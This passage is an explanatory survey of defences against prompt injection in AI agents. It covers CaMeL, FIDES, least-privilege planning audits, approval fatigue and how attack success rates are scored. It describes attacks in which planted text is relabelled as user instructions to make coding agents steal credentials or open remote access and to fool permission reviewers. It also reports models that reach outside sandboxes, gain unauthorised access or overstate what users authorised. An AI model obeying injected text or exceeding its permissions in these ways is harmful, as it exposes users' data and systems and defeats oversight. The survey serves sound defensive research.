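If a dishonest customer gives the number of someone else's invoice, the check in step 4 stops the assistant from sending it. Isolating the email alone would not prevent this, because the plan already includes fetching and sending an invoice.

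Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity, the central guarantee, as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch. CaMeL also enforces its operator's policy on each tool call, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy is sensible or that the data is true. Control-flow integrity treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it doesn't cover the attacks in *MCPTox*.

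### What the guarantee costs

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival's system, so CaMeL can probably do better than 29.9%. Still, the gap between 67% and 29.9% is large enough that a completion rate for CaMeL means little without the model and set-up.

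CaMeL seems to reduce task success less with stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They first had to document exactly what each tool returns, because the planner writes code to handle outputs it never receives.

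How much the policies add depends on the attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, and only 0.2% of the attacks on MultiAgentDojo succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports another rerun without policy checks, in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Presumably the attacks in that category worked through calls that the plan already contained, as the dishonest customer's would.

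The guarantee also does not extend from single agents to groups. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection, without policies, and asked the group to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A hostile entry in the applicant database did not change the plans of the coordinating agent or the database agent. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

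Multi-CaMeL, the proposed fix, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel. On MultiAgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

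### Objections to CaMeL

False data still gets through when it fits the agent's plan. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent misleading text, such as a false summary of a poisoned document. *Trident*'s threat model excludes the same kind of harm.

False data can also determine which branch of a plan an agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes branches in advance for likely events, such as a cookie pop-up. An advertisement that imitates such a pop-up can get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website, even though every step was in the plan. A policy is hard to write for these agents because a click at a given position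 may close a window or delete a file. This version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

It is also hard to secure context-dependent tasks, such as reading an email and adding a meeting to the calendar if the email requests one. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* argues that an attacker can try to fool the user too, and that people tire of approving actions. The paper says the deepest open problem in the area is determining which of these tasks can be secured.

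*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task from the rerun without policy checks in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program with a branch for every tool and let the file's contents determine which branch ran. An attacker who could write to the file could then call any tool without leaving the plan, so control-flow integrity offered no protection. The paper says that four independent systems leave much the same cases unsolved, and it interprets this as a limit of information-flow defences in general. That seems right, at least for this task, because the user gave the file authority, as in the README case.

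Users also have to write and maintain the security policies, as the DeepMind researchers acknowledge. Willison quotes them on this and says it makes him nervous because he struggles to think such policies through himself. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Adopting CaMeL is also a lot of work for a company that already has an agent. The company would have to rebuild the software layer that handles tool calls, according to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026).

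Labels also miss some indirect leaks. If the number of web requests an agent makes depends on a secret, someone who can count the requests may learn the secret even though the agent never sends it. The DeepMind researchers demonstrated two indirect leaks in their own system.

### FIDES and later replies

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system designed to recover some of the tasks that depend on content. Its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner may open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

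FIDES labels anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and the data it uses are trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it.

For the calendar task, the quarantined model can answer yes or no when asked whether the email requests a meeting. This gives the planner one bit of untrusted information, which is too little to carry an instruction, and a policy may allow the planner to act on it. The quarantined model would still answer yes if the meeting request were false.

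Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed with no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

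In three of the four settings, FIDES completed some of the tasks that the checks had prevented. It did worse in travel, where the policies allowed most of the necessary calls anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. These tests didn't include the restricted yes-or-no answers, so the figures don't show how well that feature works.

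With the policy checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against FIDES, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without checks. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified them after a manual review. The review excluded attacks that only altered text, as well as actions that the policies allowed. Those exclusions are reasonable for testing whether FIDES enforces its policies, but the result does not rule out false data misleading the agent or its user.

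Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, respond to the complaint about lost tasks by arguing that the usual comparison is unfair. In that comparison, the protected agent cannot ask for help, while the undefended agent acts as if a person had approved everything. They propose counting how many approvals an agent needs. Their agent, Prudentia, adds knowledge of the policies to FIDES so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals and cut total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

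Prudentia requests fewer approvals partly because it can ask the user to endorse an email containing ten tasks once, instead of approving ten separate actions. That single decision matters much more, because a user who overlooks one hostile line gives the whole email trusted status. The researchers counted approvals with no attack present and assumed that the user would grant them, so their results don't show how often users would make this mistake.

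Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework in May 2026 (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Companies that use it still have to label their data correctly. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. If the office assistant's owner labelled all notes in customer records as trusted because staff write most of them, FIDES would treat the false cancellation from the web form as trusted too.

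## Permission escalation and its different meanings

Researchers use "permission escalation" for at least four different problems. An attacker may exploit authority that the agent legitimately has. A company may give the agent more authority than its work requires. The harness may promote a stranger's text to a higher instruction level. The agent may also exceed its limits with no attacker involved. In most of these cases, the agent doesn't break any access rules, which define who may use which tool, file or record.

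| Problem | What happens with the office assistant | Does it break an access rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | It sends the customer list to a stranger whose email asked for it | No, because it may read records and send mail |
| Excessive permissions | It has a right to delete customer records that it never needs | No, because the rule itself is too generous |
| Instruction-level escalation | It passes a stranger's sentence to a second agent, which receives it as the employee's request | No, although the sentence gains authority that nobody gave it |
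| Overreach | It finds an administrator's password in a shared file and uses it to open a closed record | Yes, although the database accepts the password |

A company that searched its access logs for refused requests might therefore find no sign of any of them.

### Confused deputies and excessive permissions

Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988, in an article about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write there. The same directory contained the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. That user didn't have permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

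The operating system correctly checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the directory, but the check didn't distinguish writes needed for the compiler's own operation from writes made for the user. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. With this design, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file.

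A stranger who emails the office assistant to ask for the customer list is in much the same position as that user. The closest equivalent of Hardy's remedy would be a harness that gives the assistant access only to the record of the customer it is answering. But Hardy's compiler always followed its code, so a programmer could change it to use the user's authority for the user's files. A language model can't reliably keep the employee's authority apart from the stranger's, so software outside the model has to track which is which, as CaMeL does with its labels.

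An agent can have excessive permissions without any attack. For example, the IT department might connect the assistant through an existing database account that can change and delete every record. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so calling this escalation is a stretch. But the extra permissions determine how much an attacker can gain from a confused deputy and how much damage the agent can do by mistake. Security engineers therefore recommend least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires.

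Least privilege limits the damage a confused assistant can do, but it doesn't prevent the confusion. An assistant with only the permissions it needs can still send a record to the wrong person, because its job requires it to read records and send mail. The possible damage also depends on whether the company sets permissions for the whole job or for each request. Over a year the assistant may need every customer's record, but one morning's mail might need only six. Setting permissions for each request would expose only those six that morning instead of every record, but someone would have to work out which records each request needs.

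### How text gains authority when the harness rebuilds the input

A harness builds a new input whenever the agent hands work to a second agent, resumes a stored goal or starts a scheduled task. It copies text from earlier work into this input and gives the text a new role label. He et al. found that harnesses often lose the text's origin here. One example is boundary laundering, in which delegation turns a stranger's text into a user message.

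The researchers give each piece of text a fixed origin level (tool, user or system), which is the level at which it first entered the agent. The harness also assigns the text a level each time it builds an input. Instruction-level escalation occurs when the assigned level is higher than the origin level, even if no harm follows.

He and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection, in which hostile text keeps its low level but is written to make the model obey it anyway. Under the broader definition used for the office assistant, both are injections. The distinction is still useful because better training on the instruction hierarchy would not help when the label is wrong.

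One comparison isolates the effect of the label. An attacker used a file to ask Codex, running GPT-5.5, to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the user's machine. The agent inspected the server's code, recognised what it did and refused. A second agent received the same request as a delegated task and started the server.

The researchers then tested six coding harnesses against 13 attack objectives, which included stealing credentials, deleting a database, switching off a security monitor and opening remote access. The baseline was three existing kinds of attack that leave the text at tool level. None of these achieved any objective against Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and their best result was seven of the 13, against Gemini CLI. Attacks that escalated the text to user level achieved all 13 objectives on all six harnesses.

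"All 13" means that each attack worked at least once in up to ten attempts. Among attempts in which the text reached user level, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. Across all attempts, success ranged from 31.7% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex, with an average of about 65% over the tested configurations. The rate across all attempts is the better estimate of how often the whole attack works, while the 97.3% mainly shows how little the agents resisted after the relabelling. Each configuration contributed only 13 to 15 escalations, so small differences between harnesses mean little.

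Text can also reach system level by getting into the configuration of a custom helper agent, which the harness later loads as standing instructions. This step worked in 46.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the harness. Once that step had succeeded, the attacks succeeded in 80.3% of attempts on average when the planted instructions did not spell out the harmful behaviour. When the instructions did spell it out, the attacks succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, and in none on Claude Code. So a model may still refuse an openly harmful instruction that arrives at system level.

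### Why permission review did not stop it

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code offer automatic permission review, in which a second model checks each proposed action before it runs. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the earlier tool calls and the proposed action. It approves low-risk actions and those the user clearly requested, and blocks high-risk actions that nobody requested. This helps against ordinary injections. In tests by He and colleagues, review stopped every tool-level attack, including one that had worked on Qwen Code without review.

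After escalation, the attacks achieved all 13 objectives on all three harnesses. In the server example, Codex's reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved it; the reviewer inferred approval from the same false label that had misled the second agent.

A reviewer that was stricter about danger would stop some of these attacks, but it would also block risky actions that users want, such as deleting an old database. It would be better to record where each piece of text came from and show the reviewer that record. Multi-CaMeL's separate channels do something similar for delegation.

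He and colleagues also tested four routes that use stored goals and scheduled tasks instead of delegation, and all four achieved every objective. In Claude Code, the text of a scheduled task reaches the working agent but not the reviewer, so the reviewer has even less information. They tested that route without review, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer would have been fooled.

### Agents that exceed their limits with no attacker present

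An agent can also break a rule simply because it would help finish the job. Anthropic tests this by giving Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

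These figures appear to come from Siren, which *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes in more detail. Each scenario places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish its task. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. The 3.1% is probably much lower because it counts only cases in which the model used what it found. The office assistant would then be counted if it used a password from the payroll folder, but not if it only discovered that it could open the folder.

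The researchers designed the scenarios to be tempting, so none of these rates estimates how often an agent exceeds its limits in ordinary work. The sandboxes are also deliberately weak, so the software does not stop the model, and the rule the model breaks may exist only in its instructions or in the designers' intentions. Anthropic's proposed mitigations include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool to report weaknesses. Simple mitigations reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which suggests that much of the behaviour came from unclear limits and could be fixed without changing the model.

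Comparing Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5 is also difficult because a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly criticizes Anthropic for measuring this suspicion without estimating its effect. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, examination of the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and lower for two earlier models. These transcripts come from a different set of tests, so they don't show how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% is due to suspicion.

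A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take fewer precautions because the consequences seem unreal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real systems after evaluators told them they were in a simulation.

Evidence from real use gives a much lower rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model exceeded its limits in under 0.01% of monitored completions within the company, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. But a completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds for one request. If each task took 200 completions and each violation fell in a different task, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean a violation in about 2% of tasks. The reported rate also includes only violations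 that the monitoring caught.

### HarnessAudit and its hidden rules

An office assistant would probably use the right tool on the wrong record more often than it would do something as dramatic as using an administrator's password. For instance, it might open the file of a customer with a similar name. A test that scored only the final reply would miss this mistake if the assistant noticed it and answered correctly.

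Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to find violations that happen along the way. It has 210 tasks in eight areas, such as finance, healthcare and office work, and a typical task involves several agents with different roles. An audit proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The researchers write a task together with rules about who may use which tools and records, and what each agent may tell the others. They add decoys, such as records that look relevant but lie outside the task.
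2. The agents receive the goal and their tools, but not the rules that the auditor will apply.
3. While they work, the test software logs every tool call, every access to a resource and every message between agents. It also saves the state of the environment before and after the run.
4. After the run has ended, a program compares the logs with the hidden rules. A language model judges matters that are harder to specify, such as whether the agent's actions made sense.

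On average, a task has 55 entries that pair an agent with a tool. Only 8.5 of these are useful for the task, while 27.9 are forbidden and 18.7 are unnecessary, so the agents have many opportunities to use authority that the task doesn't need. The evidence comes from the logs, so it doesn't depend on what an agent reports about its own conduct.

The researchers tested ten combinations of model and harness. The table shows five of them, where a score of 1 means full completion or no violations. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that can run many models.

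| Harness and model | Tasks completed | Tool rules | Resource rules | Information rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| OpenClaw, ChatGPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Codex, ChatGPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

All ten combinations did worst on resource rules. The agents mostly chose plausible tools but used them on records or files outside the task. Permission systems that only control which tools an agent may call are poorly suited to preventing this, since the office assistant needs its record-lookup tool for its daily work.

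More capable combinations of model and harness also tended to commit more violations, and violations rose with the number of actions. This is partly because an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to open the wrong file. The pattern didn't always hold. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code completed more than OpenClaw and also followed the rules better, while with ChatGPT-5.4, Codex completed more than OpenClaw but followed the rules much worse. A model's result in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

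The overall score multiplies compliance with the rules by a weighted sum of task completion (0.7), the validity of the agents' actions (0.15) and stability under disturbances such as injected text (0.15). Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest, at 0.41, even though it completed fewer tasks than most of the others. Liu and colleagues give the best score as 0.32 in their discussion, but their table lists 0.41, which matches the result of their formula.

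These HarnessAudit scores measure how well agents infer the limits of a task from the task itself, not how often they disobey. An agent loses points for calling a tool that is merely irrelevant, and it can break a rule that nobody told it about. The measurement is useful because employees seldom list the records that an assistant should leave alone. But a low score could reflect excessive permissions as much as overreach by the agent, and a company could tighten those permissions without a better model.

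### What least privilege costs when it applies to each request

A language model can automatically decide which permissions each request needs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tests one such design. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write a plan. The plan names the tools the task should need, limits some of their arguments and may require the calls to follow a certain order. An ordinary program then checks each call against the plan in a few millionths of a second. Injected text can't widen the plan, because the planning model never sees it.

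In one example, the user asks who else is coming to an event and wants their email addresses. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker. The undefended agent obeys it, but the audit blocks the call because sending email isn't in the plan.

Shavit, of the security company Silverfort, applied the audit to logged AgentDojo runs of a GPT-4o model from May 2024. Each added check stopped more attacks, but the audit also objected to at least one call in more of the attack-free tasks.

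| Checks | Attack success (%) | Ordinary tasks flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – |
| Permitted tools | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| Permitted tools and arguments | 5.5 | 32.9 |
| Permitted tools, arguments and order | 3.3 | 40.4 |

The list of permitted tools provides most of the protection. The requirement on order is probably not worth having, since it stops another 2.2% of attacks while flagging another 7.5% of ordinary tasks. AgentDojo comes with a simpler defence, which Shavit doesn't claim to beat, where a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. This defence cut attack success to 6.5% with no loss of completed tasks.

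The audit's figures come from replaying old logs. The replay overstates security because it assumes that an agent gives up when the audit withholds a call, whereas a real agent might find another way to carry out the attack. It understates usefulness because it counts a blocked task as a failure, although a real agent might find another legitimate way to finish. Shavit tried a live test with the newer GPT-5.2, but none of 20 attacks succeeded even without the audit, so there was nothing for it to prevent. The drop from 45.7% to 3.3% is evidence about protecting an older agent that was easier to trick, from attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

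The office assistant would be a hard case for this design. A plan for "deal with the overnight mail" would have to include the record lookup and the send-mail tool, so the list of permitted tools wouldn't stop a stranger from getting the customer list. The plan also couldn't name the right recipients, since they depend on mail that nobody has read yet. Even on AgentDojo, where requests are usually more specific, 61% of plan steps left the arguments unconstrained.

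### Approval fatigue

When a check flags a call, the harness can block it or ask the user. Blocking makes the agent less useful, so many products ask. But people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

Shavit's figures show how quickly the requests could accumulate. If one request in a thousand involves an attack and the full audit flags 40% of the rest, a user would face about 400 false alarms for every real one. That user could reasonably expect any given alarm to be false, which is the habit an attacker needs. The figures only show how often people would have to decide, and Shavit did not test how often they would decide wrongly.

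One response is to stop asking about harmless steps. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand and let 44 of them, which only look up the user's own data, bypass the audit. When the audit checked tools and arguments but not order, this reduced the share of ordinary tasks flagged from 32.9% to 25.4%. Attack success, counted at the first step that could do damage, stayed at 4.3%. The tools have to be classified correctly, though. When Shavit also exempted the tool that fetches web pages, attack success under the full audit rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry stolen data out.

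Another option is to have a model review flagged calls before a person does. Shavit's version, called the guardian, sees the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool outputs. When lookups were exempt and order was not checked, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1% in the one set of plans tested. It overrode none of the flags on the 226 harmful calls and took about 3.6 seconds per decision. The improvement is modest, since about a fifth of ordinary tasks would still produce a question.

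Automatic review in coding harnesses replaces the person entirely with a model, which is more convenient and riskier. Anthropic used Siren to test and tune its version, called auto mode. A model reviewer doesn't get tired, but it has to infer what the user wanted from the record it receives, and the relabelling attacks exploited that inference. Shavit's plan might resist these attacks if the harness applied the plan for the original request to every agent working on that request, but the experiments used only single agents, so they don't show whether it would.

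A company can also reduce the number of questions by removing permissions. If the office assistant can write only to the address on file, the harness needs to prompt the employee only about exceptions, such as a customer who writes from a new address.

For those exceptions, the employee has an advantage over any model reviewer because the employee knows what they asked for. A false "user" label can lead Codex's reviewer to treat a server as approved by the user, but the user can recognize that they never approved it. The approval request has to show where the instruction came from for the employee to use this advantage. "Send the price list to this address?" looks like routine work, but "An unknown sender has asked for the price list by email. Send it?" gives the employee a reason to stop and think.

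## Attack success rates and what they measure

Researchers usually summarise an injection test by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves a stated goal. The rate depends on the scoring method as well as the agent, and two evaluators can score the same runs and get rates that differ more than tenfold. Many published rates come from the AgentDojo benchmark, and many later benchmarks follow its design.

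### How AgentDojo builds a test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings where an agent might work: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In each, the agent can call tools that read and change stored data, such as the bank's list of transactions.

A test combines a user task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants money sent to a different account. The researchers plant text requesting that transfer where a stranger could plausibly write and the agent will look during the user's task. After the run, one short program checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether money went to the attacker. The programs inspect the state of the simulated bank, so an agent can't pass just by saying it paid. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against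 a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

Within each setting, AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal. The first version had 629 pairs. Later versions have 949 because they add attacker goals for the office workspace. The table combines the original counts with later ones from *SecOPD* (2026) and results from *The Agent Knew* (2026), which ran AgentDojo's standard attack against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

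| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals, 2024 | Pairs, 2024 | Pairs, later versions | Attack success against gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 | 7% |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 | 64% |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 | 49% |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 | 63% |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 | 28.5% |

The overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of settings. The workspace setting now accounts for 59% of the pairs, and attacks on gpt-oss rarely succeed there. With the 2024 mix, the same four rates would average about 39%, assuming the original workspace goals were as hard as the later ones. If each setting had equal weight, the average would be about 46%.

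A low attack success rate can also reflect the agent's inability to carry out the attacker's goal, as it probably did with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo therefore also gives each attacker goal to the agent as an ordinary user request, to check whether the agent can achieve it.

### Three rates that belong together

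AgentDojo reports three rates:

- Benign utility = user tasks completed with no attack present ÷ all user tasks
- Utility under attack = attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task ÷ all attacked runs
- Targeted attack success rate = attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is met ÷ all attacked runs

The last two can overlap, since an agent may pay the bill and also send money to the attacker. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured 50.0% utility under attack and 57.7% attack success for GPT-4o without a defence. Because these total 107.7%, the agent must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 7.7% of runs. Debenedetti and colleagues originally defined utility under attack more strictly, counting only runs without adversarial side effects, so readers need to know which definition an evaluation used.

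As with Progent and CaMeL, a defense can lower the attack success rate while also reducing useful work. In tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, an injection detector reduced attack success from 57.7% to 8.0%, but benign utility also fell from 83.0% to 41.5%. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites a more extreme result for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. CaMeL's attack success rate was zero with every model in that study, but so were both utility rates.

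### Whether AgentDojo still separates models

In 2024, attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, which completed less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too. Current models resist attacks far better. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on AgentDojo's own attacker goals, and no model's attack success rate exceeded 5.9%, even with three attempts at each test position.

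They also wrote new goals that stay close to the user's request. For instance, if the user wants a recurring payment, the attacker tries to get the agent to schedule it for the wrong date. The table shows the percentage of test positions at which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | AgentDojo's goals, one attempt | AgentDojo's goals, three attempts | Nearby wrong goals, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
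| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 2.3 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2 | 5.9 | 32.2 |

The percentages imply roughly 130 test positions per model, so the gap between 1.5% and 2.3% is one successful attack. AgentDojo's original goals therefore no longer distinguish the best models well. The researchers also inserted each instruction without the persuasive framing of AgentDojo's standard attack, which may have lowered the rates.

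The last column does separate the models, but it measures success on nearby goals rather than the original ones. Few attackers would care about a payment that goes out a day late. The scoring also differs, since success on a nearby goal usually requires a matching tool call, while AgentDojo's goals require a particular final state. Still, the results show that a model with a near-zero rate on the original goals may follow instructions in tool outputs when they look like part of the job.

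Moving the attack can also change how models rank. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models the same hostile text in either a tool's output or its description. Attack success against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.8% in the output to 74.6% in the description, while for GPT-4.1 it fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order.

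AgentDojo's tasks remain useful with other attacks. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Meta kept AgentDojo's 949 pairs but let another model rewrite each injection up to six times. Most of AgentDojo's requests specify what the agent should do, so Wang and colleagues built AgentPI to test requests that don't.

### What counts as a successful attack

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a defence that adjusts a model's internal state while the model reads tool results. The paper separates three outcomes that a single success rate can hide. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to email a customer an invoice, and the assistant reads a hostile message while working on the task.

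In a tool hijack, the assistant makes a call the attacker chose, such as sending out the customer list. In parameter manipulation, it sends the invoice as requested, but to an address the attacker supplied. In contamination, it sends the right invoice to the right customer, but a phrase from the hostile message appears in the cover note. Russinovich counts the first two as compromise and reports contamination separately.

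In a hypothetical set of 100 attacked runs, 2 have tool hijacks, 9 have manipulated arguments and 14 have harmless leaks of the injected text. An evaluator who looks only for wrong tools would report an attack success rate of 2%. One who uses Russinovich's definition would report 11%, and one who looks for any trace of the injected text in the agent's calls would report 25%.

This choice affects the real results too. On the final tests with gpt-oss-20b, 11 attacks got past CounterSteer, and 10 of them manipulated an argument. A test that checked only for wrong tools would have found only one of the 11.

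The evaluator also has to decide how closely the result must match the attacker's text for an attack to count as a success. In one search, Russinovich tried 48 wordings on each of 18 test cases with the defence switched on. At least one wording worked in 15 of the 18 cases (83%). Judging from the paper's rates, about 134 of the 864 individual attempts worked (16%), but only 2 delivered the attacker's exact text (0.2%). The strictest count is reasonable if the attacker needs a particular account number to arrive. It would be misleading if the attacker only wants to spread a false rumour about a supplier, because a paraphrase would work just as well.

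A loose definition of success can overstate the attack success rate. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, rescored 258 attacked runs from an evaluation of email, file and database tools. The rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's intended tool counted as success, and 1.2% when the call's arguments also had to match the attacker's goal. In most of the runs counted under the looser rule, the agent had used the database or email tool for the user's own task.

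Success rates can differ even when two methods score the same attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) scored attacks on 19 models with both a language-model judge and a fixed set of checks. The success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the checks. Gong and colleagues used a judge for their language tasks, and its verdicts matched those of human experts in 91% to 93% of audited runs. That is accurate enough to measure a success rate of 30%, but if the true rate were 1%, the judge's mistakes could easily outnumber the real successes.

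### The same log scored three ways

In this invented log, an evaluator attacks ten of the office assistant's tasks ten times each, for a total of 100 attempts. On the invoice task, six attempts succeed, starting with the first. On the address-change task, three succeed, starting with the third. On the calendar task, only the ninth succeeds. All attempts on the other seven tasks fail.

| What the evaluator counts | Successes | Rate |
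|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 10 of 100 attempts | 10% |
| Tasks on which an attack succeeds within three attempts | 2 of 10 tasks | 20% |
| Tasks on which any of the ten attempts succeeds | 3 of 10 tasks | 30% |

All three figures are correct. The first estimates how often a single hostile email would work. The other two apply to an attacker who can keep trying, and they can't be interpreted unless the evaluator also states the number of attempts.

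Companies report attack success rates in different ways. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published rates for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5. Readers can't tell from these headline numbers which model is safer.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attacker who can send 100 emails to an agent that resists 99% of attacks therefore has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once, provided that the attempts really are independent.

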